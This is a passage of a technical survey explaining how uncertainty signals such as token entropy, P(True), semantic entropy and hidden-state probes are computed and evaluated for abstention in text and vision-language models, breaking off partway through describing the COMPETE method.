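# Uncertainty signals for abstention in language models, and whether they work on visual input

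## What abstention needs, and what it would mean for a signal to transfer

In research on language models, abstention means declining to answer a question or saying that the answer cannot be determined. Language models produce fluent text whether or not they have the information a question calls for, so developers who want a model to abstain need a way to identify doubtful answers. An uncertainty signal is a number computed for an answer that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. It can be based on low probabilities for the words of the answer, disagreement between several sampled answers, objections from other models, or a pattern in the model's internal activations. Researchers developed most of these signals on text. A signal that works on text trivia may not work when vision-language models, which are language models that also take images or video, answer questions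 about photographs, charts or footage.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in the autumn. Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, compared replies to a blind person who had photographed a package and asked, "What's the expiration date on this non dairy cheese?" A human expert wrote that the date was not visible. Google's Gemini 1.0 gave "06 05 2023". OpenAI's GPT-4V declined to answer because the image was too blurry, and asked for a clearer one.

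Both cases involve a knowledge gap, meaning the model lacks information it needs to answer the question. More training data or a web search could supply the birthday, but neither can recover the date from a blurred photograph, which would have to be retaken. The two gaps may also produce different signals. DeepSeek-V3's three conflicting dates are a warning sign, but a model can also be consistently wrong about a picture. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (Davis, 2021) quotes a complaint from an earlier review that systems asked for the color of a horse, in a picture with no horse, can answer "brown" with very high confidence. A model's language prior is the answer it would tend to give from the wording alone, and a strong prior can produce confident answers without any evidence.

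A visual gap is a knowledge gap that arises because the image or video does not show what is needed, or because the model misreads it. Davis lists the ways a picture can fall short: the object is hidden or outside the frame, the detail is too small, or the picture is too poor. None of these has a counterpart in text, where most of the standard unanswerable questions rest on a false premise. *TRAPSBench* (2026) reports that all sixteen models it covers detect impossible wording more readily than missing visual evidence. Missing evidence is also common in practice. The cheese photograph comes from VizWiz, a collection of 31,173 questions from blind people, and Davis reports that 28% of the questions are unanswerable. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018) explains that the annotators could mark a picture as unsuitable or a question as unanswerable from the image.

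Misreading matters now because it causes most of the errors current models make on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple. An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, and a second judge attributed 72%. These figures partly reflect the make-up of the test, since 58% of the questions included images. Extra reasoning does little to reduce these errors. Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low reduced the share of question families it solved without any errors by 42.4 percentage points in mathematics and 3.1 in vision. Across all models and question types, only 4% of the wrong answers were noncommittal.

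### The abstain function

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, define the task as a function f(model, question) that returns true if the model should abstain and false if it should answer. They consider three definitions of a knowledge gap. The training data may lack the fact or have taken it from an unreliable source, the model's parameters may neither encode the fact nor allow it to be inferred, or the model's answer would be incorrect, whatever the cause. They use the third definition because users read the generated text and never see the parameters or the training data.

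Judging a gap by whether the output is correct lets the same function cover images. The training data may contain thousands of cheese labels, and the parameters may encode how to read one, but the model still lacks the date on this one. If it gives a wrong date, the function counts that as a gap. The drawback is that a lucky guess counts as knowledge. If a model answers "brown" about a horse hidden behind a barn and happens to be right, it has no gap by this measure, even though it never saw the horse.

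Lack of knowledge is only one reason to decline to answer. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), bases the decision on three functions with values between 0 and 1: a(x), how answerable the question x is; c(x, y), how confident the model is in its answer y; and h(x, y), how well the question and answer accord with human values. The system abstains fully if any value is 0 and answers fully if all are 1. Otherwise, it follows the designer's chosen rule for combining them. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives an example of each reason to abstain: a question about the release date of the film *Casino Royale* that doesn't specify the version; a question about who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist; and a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock.

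The lock example involves safety refusal, which Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, define as declining a harmful or disallowed request even when the model could comply. They use epistemic abstention for cases where the model lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. An uncertainty signal is meant only for epistemic abstention, and a transcript does not always show which of the two occurred. In another example from Huh and colleagues, a user asked for the license plate number of a car in a photograph. GPT-4V declined on privacy grounds, Gemini gave a full plate number, and the human expert found the plate blurry. Scoring GPT-4V's reply as epistemic abstention would credit it with noticing the blur, which it never mentioned. Kelly and colleagues avoid this mistake by counting safety refusals separately from wrong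 answers.

Scoring also needs a rule for what counts as declining. *AbstentionBench* (2025) instructs its AI judge to count "I don't know", other expressions of high uncertainty, and replies that point out a fault in the question, but not direct answers without sufficient caveats.

### Uncertainty in the data and uncertainty in the model

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) defines aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible uncertainty from noise or ambiguity in the data, and epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty from a lack of knowledge, which shrinks with more data or a better model. Davis's questions about a photograph of a picnic include an example of each. Whether there is lemonade in the pitcher with the red lid is an aleatoric uncertainty, because nobody can see the contents. What decade the photograph dates from is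 an epistemic uncertainty, because a viewer with the right general knowledge could probably tell from the picture.

*FUSE* (2026) applies the split between data and model uncertainty to vision-language models. It represents uncertainty in the data by the spread of the vectors that encode the image and the text, and uncertainty in the model by how much the predictions vary for a fixed input. In *VLM-UQBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead sort cases by whether the uncertainty comes from the image (blur, occlusion, bad light), the question (vague or incoherent wording), or the relation between them, as when the question and picture are both clear but the picture lacks the evidence needed to answer. They consider the two-way split too coarse, partly because what counts as irreducible changes once someone can get more information.

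### How an image becomes visual tokens

A language model splits text into units called tokens and represents each one as a vector of numbers, so an image must also be converted into vectors. In the usual design, described in *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a vision encoder cuts the image into patches of fixed size, turns each patch into a vector, and refines each vector using information from the others. The resulting vectors are called visual tokens. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches. Averaging reduces the grid to 16 × 16, which leaves 256 visual tokens, and a linear projection then fits these to the width of the language model's own vectors. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 tokens per image and InternVL3.5 has 256 for a single view, according to *Contextual inference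 from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026).

Each Gemma 3 token therefore represents a square of roughly 56 × 56 pixels, and averaging can erase small print. A blurred photograph produces as many tokens as a sharp one, so the language model's input has no gap where the expiration date is illegible.

### Measuring a signal on ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. The table lists the answers from least to most uncertain. Here the uncertainty score is one minus the model's stated confidence.

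| Answer | Stated confidence | Uncertainty score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.05 | right |
| 2 | 90% | 0.10 | right |
| 3 | 85% | 0.15 | wrong |
| 4 | 80% | 0.20 | right |
| 5 | 70% | 0.30 | right |
| 6 | 60% | 0.40 | right |
| 7 | 50% | 0.50 | wrong |
| 8 | 40% | 0.60 | right |
| 9 | 30% | 0.70 | wrong |
| 10 | 10% | 0.90 | wrong |

AUROC is the chance that the signal scores a random wrong answer above a random right one; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The four wrong and six right answers make 24 pairs. Answer 3 scores above two of the right answers, answer 7 above five, and answers 9 and 10 above all six, so the signal orders 19 of the 24 pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.79. Some studies, such as the one by Wang and colleagues, use AUROC to measure how well a signal separates uncertain inputs from clean ones, and a high value there does not show that the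 signal finds wrong answers.

Coverage is the share of questions answered, and risk is the error rate among those answers. With no threshold, coverage is 100% and risk is 40%. If the system abstains whenever the score exceeds 0.35, five answers remain and one of them is wrong, so coverage is 50% and risk is 20%. The threshold also withholds answers 6 and 8, which are right. Feng and colleagues use held-out questions to choose the threshold that minimizes the total number of right answers withheld and wrong answers let through.

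Whether abstaining improves the score depends on the grading. Ordinary grading gives a point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, so answering everything scores 6 points and using the threshold scores 4. This is why Kalai and colleagues argue that standard tests reward guessing. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tests a rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues that gives t points for an abstention. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the probability of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.75, answering everything scores 6, abstaining throughout scores 7.5, and using the threshold scores 7.75.

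Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. The model in the table is well calibrated. Its five most confident answers average 84% confidence and 80% of them are right, while the other five average 38% confidence and 40% of them are right. If it instead stated 99%, 98% and so on down to 90%, with the answers in the same order, the AUROC would still be 0.79 because the ranking would be unchanged, but the model would be poorly calibrated. All ten answers would pass the old threshold of 0.35, and the risk would return to 40%.

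### Four tests of transfer

A signal developed on text transfers if it stays reliable on visual input. "Reliable" can mean four things, and a signal may be reliable in one sense but not in another.

The ranking test is whether the signal places wrong image answers above right ones, which AUROC measures. If it does, a stricter threshold should steadily lower the error rate among the questions answered. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 questions about videos and found that a threshold on stated confidence cut the error rate from 23.6% at nearly full coverage to 9.4% at 63.7% coverage. The test requires right answers as well as wrong ones. Kelly and colleagues report that Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of their failed cases, against 7% for OpenAI's, but they did not label the correct responses,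 so we can't tell whether the models hedged more when they were wrong.

The evidence test is whether the signal rises when someone removes visual evidence that the question needs. Ortiz cut the videos from about 18 frames to 6, and the median confidence stayed at 0.9. A third of the questions were of a kind that single frames can answer, so confidence should not be expected to fall on every item. It did fall on some, as holding the error near 9% now meant answering 53.7% of the questions. Wang and colleagues measure the share of items whose uncertainty score rises after an edit such as a blur. They compare it with the share that rises when the unchanged input is resampled, since sample-based scores vary slightly even without an edit.

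The threshold test is whether a cut-off set on one kind of input gives a similar risk on another, for example from text to photographs or from sharp pictures to blurred ones. This is hard even between text datasets. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports that thresholds from one set of open factual questions let through no answers on another. Moon found a milder failure with P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. At t = 0.75, a threshold on recalibrated P(True) that was moved from one trivia set to another did worse than offering the model the reply "I abstain". In contrast, *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) found that thresholds set on one collection of long factual texts kept the risk broadly on target in a second. *SIEVES* (2026) moves thresholds between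 sets of image questions and warns that the error may exceed the level set on the source data. Because thresholds can fail between text datasets, a failure on images may not be due to vision, and a fair comparison includes a move between two text datasets.

The behavior test is whether the model declines when its uncertainty signal is high. A system that applies the threshold from outside the model, as Ortiz's does, passes by construction, but a model that decides for itself may not. According to Moon, such a model would need abstention as an available reply, a usable estimate of its probability of being correct, and a threshold to apply to that estimate. In Moon's experiments on small open models, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate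 by less than one percentage point, so the models responded to the wording and hardly at all to the stakes. *VisionTrap* (2025) reports the opposite failure in preliminary trials on images, where models often identified a question as unanswerable in their reasoning but still gave a confident wrong answer.

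## How uncertainty signals are computed from a language model

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. At each step it converts the text so far into vectors called hidden states. It uses the last of these to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, converts the logits into probabilities, and draws the next token from them. Researchers can compute an uncertainty signal from the hidden states, from the token probabilities, or from the finished text alone. The provider of a closed model may release only the text, which rules out the first two kinds of signal.

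Other signals are impractical because they require too much computation. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) measures computation in multiples of what one ordinary answer requires, and the table uses roughly the same unit. To set a threshold on any signal, the developer also needs some held-out questions.

| Signal | What it measures | Access needed | Runs per question | Preparation |
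|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | How concentrated the probability is at each token | Token probabilities | 1, or 2 with a separate run for the entropy | None |
| Temperature scaling | Token probability after a correction | Token probabilities | 1 | Questions with known answers |
| Stated confidence | The figure the model writes | Text | 1 or 2 | None |
| P(True) | Probability of "true" when the model judges its own answer | Token probabilities | 2, or more if the prompt shows other samples | None, or some solved examples |
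| P(I know) | Chance of a right answer, computed before answering | Model weights | 1 | Fine-tuning on questions with known answers |
| Self-consistency | Share of samples that give the most common answer | Text | 1 per sample | None |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of meanings among samples | Text (token probabilities optional) | 11 with ten samples | A model that compares meanings |
| Kernel language entropy | Spread of meanings, allowing for partial similarity | Text | 11 with ten samples | A model that compares meanings |
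| Hidden-state probe | A pattern in the activations | Hidden states | 1 | Training on a set of questions |

### Token probability and token entropy

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Seifi and colleagues define two scores for the token at position l, where x is the question, y_l is the token the model wrote, and v runs over the vocabulary:

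NLL_l = −log p(y_l | x, y_<l)

H_l = −Σ_v p(v | x, y_<l) log p(v | x, y_<l)

The negative log-likelihood depends only on the probability of the token the model wrote, while the entropy depends on the probabilities of all the tokens it could have written. Suppose the model writes "May" with probability 0.5. If the remaining probability is all on "June", both scores are 0.69. If it is spread evenly over fifty other tokens, the negative log-likelihood is still 0.69 but the entropy rises to 2.65.

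An answer has many tokens, so their scores have to be combined. Adding the log-probabilities penalizes long answers. For example, two tokens with probability 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.81, and twenty such tokens have 0.12. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens removes this effect. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) found that this made a large difference on a question set with both short and long reference answers, but none on trivia, where the reference answers are a few words at most. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) also averaged over tokens, because harder programming problems need longer solutions and a sum would partly measure length.

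The mean, however, dilutes a single uncertain token. In a ten-token sentence giving an expiration date, nine tokens might have an entropy of 0.1 and the token for the month 2.0, for a mean of 0.29. If the model adds twenty more tokens with an entropy of 0.1, the mean drops to 0.16, although the entropy of the month token hasn't changed. The maximum stays at 2.0, but an uncertain token that is irrelevant to the answer can also raise it.

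Both scores depend on the temperature, a number T by which the model divides its logits before converting them into probabilities. Take two candidate tokens with logits of 2 and 1. At T = 1 they get 73% and 27%, and the entropy is 0.58. At T = 0.1, a common setting when answers should vary little, the first token gets more than 99.99% and the entropy is almost zero. Seifi and colleagues therefore generate the answer at 0.1 and compute the entropy in a second run at 1. They cannot just rescale the logits from the first run, because the second run may pick a different token, which changes every probability after it.

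Changing the average or the temperature does not stop differences in wording from counting as uncertainty. A model may divide its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", but Kuhn and colleagues point out that this uncertainty doesn't matter, because the two sentences mean the same thing. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) proposes computing token-level entropy in a way that accounts for how the candidate tokens are related in meaning.

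### Temperature scaling and stated confidence

Temperature scaling uses the same division to improve calibration. Feng and colleagues take questions with known answers, find the temperature that makes the model's probabilities best fit those answers, and apply it to new questions. A temperature above 1 lowers the top probability, which corrects overconfidence. Scaling never changes which option is most probable. It also doesn't change how questions rank by confidence if they have two options, and changes that ranking only somewhat if they have more. Temperature scaling therefore mainly helps calibration and does little for AUROC.

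Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest language model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. A version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for replies that people prefer, looked badly calibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. Their explanation is that this training concentrates probability on whatever earned the most reward, and they warn that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can correct.

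Stated confidence requires only the model's text output. Feng and colleagues have the model answer and then send a second prompt: "Provide the probability that your guess is correct." Seifi and colleagues ask for the probability along with the answer, which avoids a second run, and also test a version in which the model writes "UNKNOWN" instead of answering. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Feng and colleagues measured how often a threshold on each signal led Mistral-7B to the right choice between answering and abstaining. It did so 60.8% of the time with raw token probability, 60.1% after temperature scaling and 63.9% with stated confidence. Temperature scaling made almost no difference, as expected, because it hardly changes how the answers rank by confidence.

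### P(True) and P(I know)

Kadavath and colleagues introduced two signals that use the model to evaluate its own answers. For one of them, P(True), the model first answers the question. In a second prompt, the model is given the question and its proposed answer and asked whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability of "(A)", and the uncertainty score is one minus that probability.

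The researchers tested models of four sizes, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on trivia, story completion, arithmetic, math word problems, and programming. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) separated right from wrong answers but was poorly calibrated, with values typically near 50%. Adding twenty solved examples made it reasonably calibrated. Showing the model five of its own samples before it judged one of them also helped, though less for long answers. In the paper's example, the question is who was the third president of the United States. The prompt lists Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the model must judge whether "James Monroe" is correct. Answers with P(True) above 50% were much more accurate than answers overall, and the difference grew with model size.

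Two of their results are less encouraging. Smaller models' answers were easier for models of every size to judge than larger models' answers, so a model's own answers may be hard for it to judge. And when the researchers replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and twenty solved examples did not help. A model can therefore have usable probabilities for concrete options and still too rarely choose the option that rejects them all.

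P(I know) estimates how likely the model is to answer a question correctly, before it has answered. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each training question and recorded the share that were right. They then added a small output layer to the model and fine-tuned the whole model to predict that share from the question alone. The table gives the AUROC for separating questions that the largest model usually gets right from the others.

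| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematics word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The ranking partly carried over to new kinds of questions, but the calibration often did not. The classifier trained only on trivia gave uniformly low values on story completion, so a threshold set on trivia would have withheld many correct answers there.

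The signal did better on a text version of the evidence test. P(I know) was 18% for the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, although the classifier had been trained only on questions without added context. Hints for mathematics problems had a similar effect. Correct hints raised the value more than misleading ones, but misleading hints still raised it somewhat. Because the rodeo evidence was text, that result doesn't show what happens when evidence arrives as visual tokens.

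A classifier of this kind might only measure how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of equal size on different data and looked at trivia questions that only one model got right. Model A's average P(I know) was 46% on the questions that only A got right and 41% on those that only B got right, while B's average was higher on the questions that only B got right. Some of the signal is therefore specific to the model, but most seems to reflect general difficulty.

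### Self-consistency and semantic entropy

Sampling methods ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ. In the self-consistency version that Feng and colleagues use, the model writes out its reasoning and answers k times. The system abstains if the most common answer makes up less than a threshold share of the k answers.

Suppose a model gives these ten answers when asked for the capital of Australia:

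| Wording | Samples | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 3 | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra" | 2 | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 1 | Canberra |
| "Sydney" | 2 | Sydney |
| "It's Sydney" | 1 | Sydney |
| "Melbourne" | 1 | Melbourne |

Of ten answers, six mean Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne, so the share of the most common answer is 0.6. This share doesn't depend on how the other four answers are divided, so it would still be 0.6 if they named four different cities.

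Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, uses the whole distribution. After sampling, it groups the answers by meaning into clusters c, and then it computes

SE(x) = −Σ_c p(c | x) log p(c | x)

where p(c | x) is the total probability of the answers in a cluster. If token probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in the cluster takes its place. In the example, the sum is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. With four different cities in place of Sydney and Melbourne it would be 1.23. The highest possible value for ten samples is ln 10, or 2.30.

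The grouping is essential because without it the six wordings in the example would count as six different answers, and the entropy would be 1.70 instead of 0.90. The error can be much larger. Ten different ways of writing "Canberra" would score 2.30 without grouping, the same as ten different cities, and 0 with it. Ten identical answers also score 0, whether they are all "Canberra" or all "Sydney".

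The method treats two answers as having the same meaning if each entails the other, so that if either is true, the other must be too. Kuhn and colleagues checked this with DeBERTa, a small language model trained to recognize entailment. They gave it the question along with each answer, since "Paris" on its own is not a statement. On at most 300 hand-labeled cases per dataset, its judgments matched the human labels 92.7% of the time for trivia and 95.5% for conversational questions. The comparison adds little computation, because DeBERTa is far smaller than the model that writes the answers and the method compares each new answer with only one member of each cluster.

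The experiments used the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, an open model from 2022, and about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the model got 50.6% right and semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83. The ten samples contained on average 1.9 distinct meanings when the model was right and 3.9 when it was wrong, and using the number of meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79. On CoQA, where each question comes with a passage containing the answer, semantic entropy reached 0.77 and the count 0.66. A sampling temperature of 0.5 worked best, because the samples varied too little at lower temperatures and too many of them were wrong at higher ones.

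Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested the method more widely in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). They ran each of six models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions (trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and arithmetic word problems) and had the models answer in full sentences. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for ordinary entropy without grouping, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on hidden states. The version of semantic entropy that only counts samples did about as well as the one that uses token probabilities.

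Biographies need an extra step, since two accounts of a life can differ just because one begins with family and the other with work. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 little-known people, split the texts into 150 factual claims, and generated questions that each claim would answer. They then measured the semantic entropy of new answers to those questions. This method had a higher AUROC than both alternatives they tried, although P(True) gave slightly higher accuracy once the system had rejected the most doubtful 20% of claims.

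Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. One model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, answered "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in others. Both answers were right, but the method put them in separate clusters and so indicated uncertainty. Questions with many right answers cause a related problem. A model asked to name any composite number up to 100 could give ten different right answers and get the maximum uncertainty score. Kadavath and colleagues had tried plain entropy over 200 samples and found that it worked worse on programming problems as models grew, because larger models found more varied correct solutions. Grouping by meaning might not help there, since two correct programs may differ in more than wording.

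Researchers disagree about which kind of uncertainty semantic entropy measures. Kuhn, Farquhar and their colleagues do not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) derives semantic entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, the spread inherent in the output, whereas *Kernel Token Contradiction* takes account of meaning to isolate epistemic uncertainty. As the composite-number case shows, high semantic entropy indicates a knowledge gap only if the question has a single right answer, so using it to decide when to abstain requires caution.

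Drawing ten samples per question takes a lot of compute. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the number with a Bayesian estimate of the entropy. It reached the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average, which would cut ten samples to about six.

### Kernel language entropy

Semantic entropy treats two answers as either the same or different, so "1998" is as far from "1 October 1998" as it is from "1875". Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, replace the clusters with degrees of similarity. An entailment model compares every pair of samples in both directions, and each direction adds 1 to the pair's similarity for entailment, 0.5 for a neutral verdict and 0 for a contradiction. The similarities define a graph with the answers as its nodes. A standard formula, the heat kernel, turns the graph into a matrix K that also reflects indirect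 connections between answers, scaled so that its diagonal entries add up to 1. The score is the von Neumann entropy of this matrix, a measure from quantum physics:

KLE(x) = −Tr[K log K] = −Σ_i λ_i log λ_i

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of K.

In the simplest case, there are two answers with similarity s between 0 and 1, and the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. At s = 0, both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the score is 0.69, the same as the semantic entropy of two equal clusters. The score falls to 0.56 at s = 0.5 and to 0 at s = 1.

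Nikitin and colleagues prove that semantic entropy is a special case of their measure. The proof builds a matrix with one block for each cluster, and every entry in a block is the cluster's probability divided by its number of members. For the Canberra example, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the entropy is again 0.90. The matrix arithmetic takes almost no compute compared with generating the ten samples.

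The researchers compared the methods on 60 combinations of model and dataset, and the heat-kernel version was the best overall. With Llama 2 70B Chat, its AUROC was 0.84 on trivia, against 0.77 for semantic entropy, and 0.87 on biology questions, against 0.74. With Falcon 40B, however, semantic entropy was slightly ahead on Google searches, at 0.78 to 0.76. P(True) did much better here than in the *Nature* study. With the Llama model, it beat semantic entropy on four of the five datasets and came within 0.02 of kernel language entropy on the same four. Part of the reason may be that this study grouped answers with DeBERTa and the *Nature* study with GPT-3.5. The ranking of signals thus depends on implementation details, even when the models and datasets are much the same.

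### Hidden-state probes

A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. It is usually trained on questions with known answers to predict whether the model's answer is right. Feng and colleagues use the activations for the question, while others use those at the end of the answer. Once trained, the probe takes almost no compute to run.

Such probes tend to lose accuracy on unfamiliar questions, as the classifier of Farquhar and colleagues did. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a probe to predict semantic entropy instead. They sampled ten answers to each training question, computed the semantic entropy, and labeled it high or low, using the threshold that minimized variation within the two groups. They then trained a logistic regression to predict the label from a single hidden state, either at the last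 token of the question or near the end of the answer. Training requires questions but not their correct answers, and sampling is needed only during training.

The probe predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. It did nearly as well from the question alone, so a system could abstain before generating an answer. At detecting wrong answers, it did about as well as ordinary probes on datasets it was trained on. On a dataset left out of training, it beat them in all six settings, by 0.02 to 0.11 AUROC. It still did worse than full semantic entropy computed from ten samples. One of its highest scores may also be inflated, because the biology dataset contains many yes-or-no questions, which allow few distinct meanings, and a probe could score well there just by recognizing the type of question.

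Kossen and colleagues also tested how written evidence affects uncertainty signals. When they gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimate fell too, although its training data included no questions with passages. P(I know) also responds to written evidence in the prompt.

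### Errors that repeat in every sample

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with the random seed. They say it does not cover cases where a model has learned something false and repeats it. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this exclusion matters. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the wrong answer, and tested each signal separately on these errors and on the rest. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two datasets, one of trivia and one of science questions.

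| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy does poorly on repeated errors almost by definition, since a wrong answer that never varies scores close to 0. It can even do worse than chance, because some right answers vary and so score as more uncertain than the repeated errors. The drop in the other signals is more informative because none of them depends on disagreement between samples. Repeated errors also get high token probabilities, and the model tends to rate them correct when it judges its own answer. Probes perform best, so the hidden states contain some information that the samples lack, but even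 probes lose accuracy on every model and dataset.

The problem may be relatively worse in larger models. Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error on the science questions in Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, errors that vary became much rarer while the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly, so repeated errors made up a growing share of the total.

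*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) finds that models can give wrong answers with high certainty even when they know the right one, and that existing remedies do little about it. *HACK* (2025) identifies such cases by first checking that a model consistently answers a question correctly when asked directly, then looking for prompts with the same meaning that lead it to a wrong answer. Comparing answers across different wordings could expose errors of this kind that resampling a single prompt can miss.

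A second model can help detect some of the remaining repeated errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Tan and colleagues improved detection of repeated errors for all four models by adding a probe on a second model's hidden states.

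## Comparisons of abstention methods on text questions

In 2024, Feng and colleagues introduced two methods that use a second model to catch errors that the first one repeats. They compared these methods with 11 existing ones on Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-70B and ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5). All three models are far weaker than current ones, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest, but few later studies cover as many methods. The study used four multiple-choice tasks: MMLU, Knowledge Crosswords (questions that combine several linked facts), HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a text) and Propaganda (naming the persuasion tactic in a long news article).

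### The eleven baselines

| Group | Method | The system abstains when | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Token probability | The probability is below a threshold | Needed |
| Calibration | Temperature scaling | The rescaled probability is below a threshold | Needed |
| Calibration | Stated confidence | The stated figure is below a threshold | Needed |
| Training | Hidden-state probe | A classifier on the activations for the question predicts an error | Needed |
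| Training | External verifier | RoBERTa, a small language model, reads the question and answer and predicts an error | Needed |
| Training | Instruction tuning | The fine-tuned model writes that it doesn't know | Needed |
| Prompting | Self-reflection | The model labels its own answer false | Not needed |
| Prompting | More information | The model says it needs more information | Not needed |
| Prompting | Generate and match | An answer written without seeing the options matches none of them | Not needed |
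| Consistency | None of the above | The model picks this added option | Not needed |
| Consistency | Self-consistency | The most common of five answers has too small a share | Needed |

Unlike the other methods, instruction tuning changes the model itself. Feng and colleagues had the model answer the held-out questions, kept its right answers, and replaced each wrong one with an apology for not having enough knowledge. They then fine-tuned the model on these examples.

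They had two objections to these baselines. The first is that most of them rely on a model to evaluate its own output. A model that has made up an answer may accept it when checking it, because whatever produced the error also affects the check. The results fit this concern. The prompting methods had the lowest average abstain accuracy (the share of decisions to answer or abstain that were correct), at 0.475, compared with 0.553 for consistency methods, 0.576 for training and 0.595 for calibration.

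The other objection is that seven of the eleven methods need held-out questions, and a method tuned on one kind of question may fail on another. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one dataset and tested it on another, or moved the training examples between models, abstain accuracy fell by as much as 33.8%. On Knowledge Crosswords, where most answers were wrong, instruction tuning taught the model to abstain on every question.

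### COOPERATE and COMPETE

COOPERATE collects reviews of an answer and has a judge decide whether to accept it:

1. The model answers the question.
2. Three reviewers comment on whether the answer is correct. In the "self" version, the same model plays all three. Before each review it writes a passage of background knowledge, focusing in turn on facts, common sense and mathematics. In the "others" version, the reviewers are different models.
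3. The model reads the three reviews and labels the answer true or false. If the label is false, the system abstains.

COMPETE tests whether the model keeps its answer when it reads a passage that supports a different one:

1. The model answers the question.
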